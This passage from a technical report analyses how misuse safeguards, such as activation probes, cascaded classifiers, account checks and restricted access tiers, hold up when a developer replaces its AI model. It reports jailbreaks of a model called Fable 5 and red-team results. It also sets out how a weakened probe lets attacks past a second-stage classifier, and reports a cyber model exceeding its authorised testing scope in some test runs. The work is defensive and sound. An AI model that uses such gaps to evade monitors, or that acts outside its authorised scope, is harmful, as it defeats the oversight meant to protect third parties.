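A new model may also write or act in ways the classifier's training data didn't cover. Anthropic found that the reasoning text of Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, was denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models. Tool use is probably a bigger problem than style, because a model that can run programs may spread harmful work over many steps that each look ordinary. In one test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. If a successor finished the same work in fewer turns, a classifier that still needed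 as many turns to flag it might do so too late.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a safeguard on a model already in use. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June, knowing that its safeguards weren't perfect. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, though not whole long tasks.

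On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

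Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) independently reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a press account, repeats this figure but attributes it to the company. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

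Anthropic considered the original bypass minor because every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so outsiders could check at least part of the claim.

### Whether the new classifier reads text or activations

At launch, Fable 5's cyber safeguard combined a probe with a separate language model. The probe screened all traffic, and suspicious conversations went to the language model, which used the probe's result in deciding whether to block them. The language model doesn't need Fable 5's activations, since it also worked with Opus 4.8.

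Anthropic didn't announce whether it retrained the probe or the separate language model in June. It describes its classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems", which fits the language model better, so the new classifier probably reads text. But the language model only sees conversations that the probe passes on. If the probe had missed those that used the reported technique, Anthropic would have had to change the probe or its threshold too, and the company's account doesn't rule that out.

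Anthropic trained and installed a new classifier within 19 days, and it mentions no retraining of Fable 5 itself. The work may have taken much less time, because those 19 days also included reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. The ability to update a safeguard quickly without retraining the model is the strongest practical argument for keeping the safeguard separate from the model's weights.

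The repair made the service less useful because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model and the user gets a notice. Through the programming interface, the request fails unless the customer has set up a fallback.

The repair is also narrow, because the 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Young's results show that a classifier can do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones. Attackers can also adapt to updated safeguards. Before the launch, the testing company Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, running on Opus 4.8. The company got it working against the launch version after five days of work.

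A new classifier also doesn't change how the model responds to the requests it receives. Fable 5 would presumably still respond to the reported technique if the request bypassed the classifier. Anthropic can prevent requests from bypassing it because the model runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The developer of an open-weight model can't, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.

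### Later changes to the same safeguards

In August 2026 Anthropic rebuilt another of Fable 5's classifiers to make it less strict. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules over several weeks, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic didn't say how much recall changed, so it is hard to judge whether the new version protects less well than the old one.

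The weaker model that receives blocked requests had changed from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. This kind of swap is easy to miss because the main model and the classifier both stay in place. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but if the fallback model improves with each release, sending dangerous requests to it provides less and less protection.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the model has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. This is the clearest public example of a developer keeping its safeguards in one field when releasing a new model. But any probes among those safeguards may have needed retraining, so the example doesn't show that every trained component stayed the same.

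The cyber safeguards changed more. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks. Even so, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than before, which it attributes partly to allowing the search for flaws. It hasn't said how much of the drop came from this more permissive rule and how much from a better classifier.

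## What breaks when a safeguard combines a probe with a separate classifier?

A probe can save most of the compute that a separate classifier would use by deciding which conversations the classifier has to check. But if the probe gets worse after a model swap, some attacks never reach the classifier, even though the classifier still works. In the production system that Anthropic described in January 2026, the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so a worse probe can cause errors in both the screening and the final decision.

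### Anthropic's production system

To make Anthropic's text-only cascade of two exchange classifiers cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced its small first classifier with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every conversation while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores (the scores before the σ function):

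final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers combined the scores because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. They tested an earlier probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 conversations from past red-teaming. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did about which conversations were most suspicious, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

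From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the full system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations that reached the second stage. The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier designs, with the cost of the oldest set to 100.

| System | Needs the guarded model's activations | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
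| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | No | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | No | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | No | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Yes | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of an open model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion.

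The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of its 2025 system and reports an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues built a version of the old design for their comparison, and its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused less often than the new system.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover. None of their strategies got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight test questions.

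Adding the probe brings this saving, but it also makes a portable system depend on one model. The researchers' standard probe reads every layer, and it let more attacks through when it read fewer layers. A probe that reads every layer won't fit a new model with a different number of layers, even if each layer's list of activations is the same length.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues paired their cyber-misuse probe with a language model that needs no special training. An operator gives this model a fixed set of instructions and the user's prompt, and it judges whether the prompt is an attack. The probe has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

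- at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless
- between τ₁ and τ₂, it asks the language model
- at or above τ₂, it treats the prompt as an attack

The language model therefore checks only the prompts for which the probe's result is uncertain. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

The researchers tried several Gemini models in the second stage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked best. These are the error rates of the probe and of Flash when each worked alone:

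| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe was better at known jailbreaks and very long prompts, while Flash was better at attacks that depend on a story or a longer conversation. The cascade, in which the probe passes some prompts to Flash, had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

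The second-stage judge's instructions are a text file, so an operator can reuse them after a model swap. But in this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and the model that the probe guarded. If an operator replaced Flash everywhere, both the activations that the probe reads and the judge would change. Keeping the old Flash as the judge would avoid the second change for as long as that model remained available.

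### How a weaker first stage lowers recall

Suppose the first stage of a simple cascade passes on 99% of attacks, and the second stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives. The system's recall is

0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94

If a model swap cuts the first figure to 85%, recall becomes

0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The system now misses 19% of attacks instead of 6%, although the separate second-stage classifier hasn't changed. Even with a perfect classifier at that stage, the system would miss at least 15%.

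This calculation assumes that the second stage still catches 95% of the attacks it receives, but the attacks that no longer reach it may be unusually hard or easy to catch. For example, the second stage might have received 99 of every 100 attacks and caught 94, and now receive only 85 of those 99. If it would have caught all 14 of the lost attacks, the system now catches 80. If the 14 include the five it would have missed, the system catches 85. The true figure would lie between 80% and 85%.

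Anthropic's production system can do worse than this, because the probe's score also counts toward the final score in the second stage. Suppose an attack gets a raw score of 2 from the probe and 3 from the classifier, and the system blocks anything above 2. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.45, so the system blocks the attack. If a model swap lowers the probe's score to 1, the attack may still reach the second stage, but its final score falls to 1.9 and the system lets it through. The classifier's score would have to rise by about 1.2 points to make up for each point the probe's score dropped.

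Fable 5's cyber safeguards had a similar dependence at launch. An operator that tests only the separate classifier after changing the model could therefore find no problem with it, even though the whole system misses more attacks.

### When the probe passes on too much

A model swap can also raise the scores of harmless conversations. If Anthropic's probe passed on three times as much traffic, the second stage would check 16.5% of conversations instead of 5.5%. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the second stage accounts for nearly all of the 3.5 units in the cost table. If the extra conversations were of average length, the total would rise to about 10.5 units, still well below the 27.8 units of the cascade without a probe. By the same calculation, the probe would save money until it passed on about 44% of traffic.

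A threefold rise is plausible. In one version of their tests, Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts on the old model, which is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes on. After the update, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in five of 18 tests, and more than tripled in three of those. In another test it fell by about 89%. The tests used small open models and did not involve a cascade.

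In a simple cascade, the extra traffic mainly adds expense and delay, because the second stage can still clear harmless conversations. The other two designs give less protection against false alarms. In Anthropic's system, a higher probe score also raises the final score, so the system may refuse more harmless requests. If a harmless prompt's score rises past τ₂, Google DeepMind's design flags it without checking it with the language model.

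| Design | If the probe's scores fall | If the probe's scores rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple cascade | Fewer attacks reach the second stage | The second stage does more work |
| Anthropic's production system | Fewer attacks reach the second stage, and those that do get lower final scores | The second stage does more work, and the system may refuse more harmless requests |
| Google DeepMind's cascade | More attacks fall below τ₁ and pass without a second check | More harmless prompts rise above τ₂ and get flagged without a second check |

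A change in the share of traffic that reaches the second stage is a useful warning sign because the operator can measure it without labels. A sudden fall deserves as much attention as a rise, even though it lowers costs. But a steady share doesn't prove that the probe still works. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the share could stay at 5.5% even if the probe sent far fewer attacks to the second stage.

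### Running the system without the probe

An operator whose new probe isn't ready can go back to the cascade of two text classifiers. By Anthropic's figures, the cascade uses about eight times as much compute as the system with the probe (27.8 units instead of 3.5).

Without the probe, the cascade needs about eight times as much computation, but this can still be manageable. Anthropic estimates that the system with the probe would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, so the cascade without it would add about 8%. If each new model stayed in service for eight weeks and the operator spent the first week without a probe, the average would be just under 2%. These percentages would be higher for a model that takes less computation to serve, because the classifiers would still need the same amount.

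It is hard to tell how much protection the operator would lose without the probe. Red-teamers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries against the cascade without a probe, and one in 198,000 against the production system. Even if the production system failed at the rate observed for the cascade, red-teamers would still see one failure or none in 198,000 queries about half the time. The two systems also guarded different models. The tests on stored jailbreaks are better evidence that the probe helps, because the probe and classifier together clearly beat two text classifiers, so the fallback is probably somewhat weaker.

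Before the swap, the operator needs a small, trained first-stage classifier for this fallback, enough computing capacity to run it on all traffic, and a separate threshold for the Haiku classifier, because the production threshold applies to the combined score. Without the first-stage classifier, the operator could run the Haiku classifier on every conversation, but that would cost about 18 times as much as the system with the probe.

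Going without the probe would be harder in Google DeepMind's design, because running Flash on every prompt would cost roughly 50 times as much as the cheapest cascade that outperformed it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, would presumably cost less, but it missed 55% of the attacks in very long prompts.

The operator may not need the fallback for long, because Anthropic's probe doesn't need much training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on about a quarter of their available conversations and found that more didn't help. They labelled these conversations with a classifier built on the guarded model, but the original labels from their artificial data worked about as well, so a developer doesn't have to build a new labelling classifier first.

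The researchers' training method makes the old probe harder to repair. They recompute activations during training instead of saving them, because activations from every layer take up so much space. A developer that works this way has no stored activations from the old model, so it can realign the old probe only while it can still run that model.

### What the developers say about new releases

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues describe a procedure for replacing the model their probes run on. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini, but they don't say whether those probes are part of a cascade.

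Anthropic's releases suggest that it trains probes before launch. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying new probes to flag possible misuse in real time, and SC Media described them as specific to cybersecurity. Together with the separate probes for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this makes it unlikely that the company leaves an old probe running on a new model. But none of this shows how long retraining takes, or whether the company has ever run a new model without a probe while retraining one.

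Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections for its more capable models and says they are tested through bug bounties and other red-teaming. The company plans to publish such a report every three to six months, less often than it releases models. A reported test result may therefore describe a probe that Anthropic has already replaced.

A release can still carry risks after the probe is retrained. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. Changing the model, the probe and the thresholds together can introduce such bugs in several places. For instance, the software might read the wrong layers or apply the old threshold to the new scores. Testing the probe and the classifier separately wouldn't catch these mistakes, so Cunningham and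 colleagues recommend testing the whole system end to end.

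## Do account controls and access tiers carry over?

The records behind account controls carry over to a new model almost unchanged. A developer keeps its verified users, bans, contracts and review staff, because none of these depends on the model's weights. But it must reconsider how much each group of users may do, since the same permission can be more dangerous with a more capable model. Under OpenAI's rules in late November 2026, a vetted security team could lose its access to looser safeguards just by upgrading to a newer model.

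### From identity check to suspension

OpenAI has published detailed rules for one such system, its programme for security professionals. The programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and its access tiers are now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company checks the user as well as the request. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to fix the software or break into it, and the request alone often doesn't show which.

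An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential so that it can't be copied. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they want to use the models. The organisation's administrators then choose which staff and projects get access. Users must agree to a policy against cyber abuse and may test only systems they own or have permission to test. After approval, the user still has to switch on the looser safeguards.

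OpenAI continues to monitor accounts after approving them. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated systems that look for suspicious activity on models with a High or Critical cyber rating, the top two levels in its classification of dangerous capabilities. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can suspend the customer's access to those models. Suspensions appear to last seven days, and customers can appeal.

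Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. A user may probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts, or split a harmful project into steps that look harmless. The developer needs some record of past activity to find these patterns, and it can keep that record when it replaces the model.

### What a new model reopens

| Control | What the developer keeps | What it has to decide or check again |
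| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | The record of who passed | Whether the check is strict enough |
| Bans | The list of banned users | Which conduct now justifies a ban |
| Usage monitoring | Account histories, software and staff | How many flags lead to a suspension |
| Contracts | The agreed rules | Which models and tasks they cover |
| Access tiers | The members of each tier | What each tier permits on the new model |

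The calculation that set a classifier's threshold earlier also works for admitting people. Suppose that a share q of the people who pass a check will misuse the model. Let B be the benefit of admitting a legitimate user and H the harm from admitting a misuser. Admitting the group is worthwhile when

(1 − q)·B > q·H

which is the same as

q < B / (B + H)

If H is 999 times B, the developer can accept up to one misuser per 1,000 approved users. If the next model makes misuse ten times as harmful and the benefit stays the same, the limit falls to about one in 10,000. A check that lets through one misuser per 5,000 approved users was good enough for the old model but isn't for the new one, even with the same users. Developers don't know q precisely, so they can't simply calculate how strict the check should be.

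A model swap can also increase wrongful suspensions, even if the suspension threshold stays the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the developer suspends any account with five flags in a week. A legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests a week gets one false flag on average. If the flags are independent, that user reaches five in about 0.4% of weeks. If the new model's replies double the false positive rate, the user reaches five in about 5.3% of weeks, a 14-fold increase. Real flags probably cluster around particular tasks, so the true figures would differ.

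An account control can depend on the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's training makes it refuse more strictly when an account is flagged as higher risk. OpenAI can keep the flags when it changes models, but it has to train the next model to respond to them.

### The same weights with fewer safeguards

Anthropic runs one model under two sets of safeguards, as the public Claude Fable and as the less restricted Claude Mythos, which is its restricted-access tier. Because the two share weights, Anthropic doesn't have to train a separate model for that tier in each generation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* likewise describes Anthropic's Glasswing programme as giving vetted users capabilities that the company's public models might block.

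OpenAI introduced a similar tier, Daybreak Blue, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the tier gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. The refusal training in the model's weights remained. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and do better at some specialised security tasks.

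OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

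Removing the system-level safeguards raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, while additional training raised it by another 93 points. For the requests tested, nearly all the remaining restriction was therefore in the weights. OpenAI designed this test around the most sensitive requests, so Blue probably makes more difference to ordinary defensive work.

If the shared model has strict refusal training, Mythos users will still get refusals after Anthropic removes the other safeguards. Anthropic could train the shared model to refuse less, but the public version would then depend more on its classifiers and probes. Anthropic might also adjust refusals with different system prompts, as it did for self-harm, but that depends on how well the model follows them.

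### A separate model for each generation

OpenAI's method avoids this compromise because the public model can keep strict refusals while the restricted model loses many of them. But it ties the access tier to particular model weights.

The first widely announced example was GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. It could also analyse compiled programs for flaws without their source code. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI could reuse the training data and the list of approved customers, but not the changes to GPT-5.4's weights. OpenAI has since produced GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

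Each new variant takes time. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber about two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, nine weeks after Astra. Twelve days after GPT-6 Cyber came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so vetted customers had to choose between a specialised model built on the older Astra and a newer general one.

Each variant also needs its own tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test that included writing up the flaws it found. OpenAI thinks the model did worse there because it wrote shorter reports. The company also had to assess whether the extra training had raised the model's cyber capability from High to Critical, and concluded that it hadn't.

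Successive variants haven't always had the same purpose. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview was mainly meant to be more permissive, not to add much capability. But OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A customer OpenAI had vetted for GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore wasn't necessarily suitable for GPT-6 Cyber.

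OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. By OpenAI's own figures, which International Business Times reported, the model went outside that scope in 0.07% of test runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This training supports the contractual rule against testing other people's systems. OpenAI can reuse the rule unchanged, but it has to train and test the behaviour again for every variant. A dishonest user could still describe a victim's system as authorised. OpenAI added checks for whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation.

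Customers may not notice when the weights behind a tier change. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes a model name that points to whichever specialised cyber model OpenAI currently selects. In September 2026 that was GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI points the name to a different model, customers get that model without changing their software.

### Trusted Access for Cyber from February to November 2026

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could get wider access | New requirements or restrictions |
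| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified users in a pilot, with more permissive models by invitation | Identity checks |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Further checks for the highest tiers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a preview | Stronger login security from 1 June |
| June | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 30 partners | Access only through a partner programme |
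| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Blue and Red customers | Hardware keys for individuals |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Nobody at first for advanced work such as exploit creation | Critical cyber rating |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red customers | Separate approval and approved networks |

At first, the programme also helped customers whom OpenAI's safeguards had wrongly restricted. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, accounts that lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining. OpenAI recognised that joining wouldn't suit everyone, so it planned to rely less on account-level checks and more on checks of individual requests.

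By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but it limited its most permissive model to a smaller group. In June, CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use the updated specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The company did the same in November. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers first and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers the same day. It planned to offer the newer model to the rest over the following weeks. This gives OpenAI some experience with a model before it admits more users, but it also means customers in a tier aren't guaranteed access to that tier's newest model.

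GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of users' verification carrying over to a new model without their permission to do advanced work. OpenAI had already verified thousands of defenders when it launched Astra. But Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI limited the model to defensive tasks, such as secure code review, and planned to give trusted Daybreak users more access later.

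In April, OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for upcoming models, though it expected to need broader defences in the long term. Less than five months later, it had released a model with a Critical rating and was asking existing members for more proof that they controlled their accounts. It first planned to require hardware keys from 1 September, but later gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply. Those who didn't could lose access even though they had passed the original identity check.

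OpenAI also narrowed the options for individuals. In August, it described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, except for a few who already had Red access.

Reusing a list of verified users can also preserve past verification errors. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts the error affected or whether any belonged to someone who should never have had access.

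### Losing permissions by upgrading

Under OpenAI's rules in late November 2026, approval for Daybreak didn't apply equally to every model. "Reduced" means fewer refusals than under the standard safeguards.

| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, with one exception | Reduced |
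| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

The exception covers Blue users in an organisation that also has Red approval. They can get reduced refusals on the three models in the second row, but not on the two GPT-6.2 models.

Under these rules, a team with only Blue approval gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but loses them if it upgrades to GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week later, even though the team's identity, contract and intended work haven't changed. The team can stay on the older model or apply for Red. OpenAI said it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and suggested that Blue users who wanted them use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna in the meantime.

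The restriction on Astra is understandable given its Critical rating, but it has a drawback. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers complained that Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Whether stricter access makes people safer therefore depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere, and the developer has to reconsider that as other models improve.

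Blue users can also mistake a model's refusals in a test for a lack of ability. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote exploits, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them. OpenAI's rules normally give Blue users the standard safeguards on Astra, so the result is better evidence of what the tier permits than of how capable the two models are.

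### How much misuse account controls catch

There is some evidence that account monitoring detects misuse, but not enough to estimate what share of misuse it catches. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by malicious cyber actors and groups trying to distil its models. OpenAI must have detected at least some of these attempts to report them, but nobody knows how many it missed. The increase could reflect more attackers, more customers or better detection. OpenAI's main announcements about Trusted Access from February to August give no figures for banned members, false identities or misuse by approved users.

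An attacker who steals only a password can't log in to an account that requires a hardware key. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, so a stolen API key should be less useful. Neither measure stops an approved user from deliberately misusing the model.

Identity checks have a similar limit, because they can confirm who someone is but not what they intend. They may also leave out information that later matters. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it couldn't reliably tell from its customer records which users were foreign nationals.

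If a company builds an app on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may see all the app's users as one customer. OpenAI therefore asks the company to attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. It can then suspend one person, after human review and warnings, whereas without identifiers it may suspend the whole organisation. But a suspended user who opens a second account with the app may get a new identifier if the company's own checks don't detect that it's the same person.

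OpenAI avoids much of this problem for Daybreak by prohibiting resale and use in customer-facing products. It can put that rule in every contract for any model, but it still has to detect customers who break it.

Developers can also see less about the user and the purpose of a request when their models are offered through another company's cloud platform. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models on such platforms for this reason. It now offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. In late November, the models OpenAI listed for Daybreak on Bedrock were still from the GPT-5.6 generation, so a customer there might keep its access tier but wait longer for new models.

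### Customers whose data the developer doesn't keep

Some businesses have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing them. This makes it harder to spot misuse spread over several conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a partial solution called Private Safety Processing. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related activity and give OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, but its staff can't see the underlying text. The customer can investigate the alert and choose whether to share the conversations.

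Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that the design was feasible but that alerts would be hard to verify. He contrasted it with the approach of Anthropic, which keeps enough content to investigate a case itself. He also said that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information.

A developer that has saved conversations can run an improved classifier over them and find misuse that the old one missed. If it has only the old signals, it can't do this unless the customer has kept the text and agrees to help. The alerts carry over, but misuse that never produced an alert may be impossible to find later.

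Private Safety Processing, a new monitoring method, has already allowed OpenAI to relax a rule on who can use a restricted model, even though the model was more dangerous. In April, OpenAI warned that customers without data retention might face limits on its most permissive models. By November, these customers could use GPT-6 Cyber if they had the required approval and had set up Private Safety Processing.

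### What an application builder loses by changing vendor

A developer's account records carry over when it replaces its own model, but many don't when a company moves its app to another developer's model. OpenAI's approval applies to a particular person, organisation or project using its services. A security team with OpenAI's Daybreak Red approval would have to apply again to use Claude Mythos, and Anthropic might decide differently.

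The builder also loses the old vendor's history of its users. Suppose OpenAI has suspended one user of an app after repeated attempts to write malware. If the builder moves to Anthropic, Anthropic has no record of those attempts, and the user could regain access unless the builder has banned them itself. The builder can prevent this by keeping its own records of bans, warnings and user identifiers, subject to privacy law and its agreements with users. But it may not know which requests led OpenAI to act, especially if it doesn't keep conversations.

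Contracts should be checked separately because vendors may allow different uses and keep data for different lengths of time. Even with OpenAI, approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, and buying a service doesn't guarantee access to a restricted tier. A builder that needs both zero data retention and restricted-tier access should arrange them with the new vendor before switching off the old model.

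If the builder moves to a model it hosts itself, it can keep its own customer records and rules, but it needs staff and software to monitor accounts and enforce those rules.

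## What must be tested again, and what can be prepared before the new model exists?

A developer has to repeat every test whose result depended on the old model, even for a safeguard it hasn't changed. It can do much of the preparation before the new model exists, including writing the harmful test requests, assembling the red team and writing the standard that the safeguards have to meet. It can't set the final thresholds until the model is finished, or measure the false alarm rate precisely until people are using it.

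Suppose a text classifier caught 99% of a list of attacks on the old model. If it reads only prompts, it will still catch 99% of that list after the swap. But this figure may not show how well the classifier will protect the new model. Attackers will write new prompts to suit the new model, that model's replies may read differently, and each attack that gets through may do more damage.

### Which parts of a safety case are about the model

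A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. A control case is an argument that safeguards keep the risk low even though the model is capable enough. A more capable successor can invalidate an inability case even if nothing else about the service has changed.

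*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the expected harm stays below a set level, and splits that claim into smaller ones with separate evidence. The last column of this table is an inference from the wording of the claims, not part of the paper.

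| Claim | Evidence in the example | After a model swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model adds serious risk only through one known route | Experts' reading of dangerous-capability tests | Test again |
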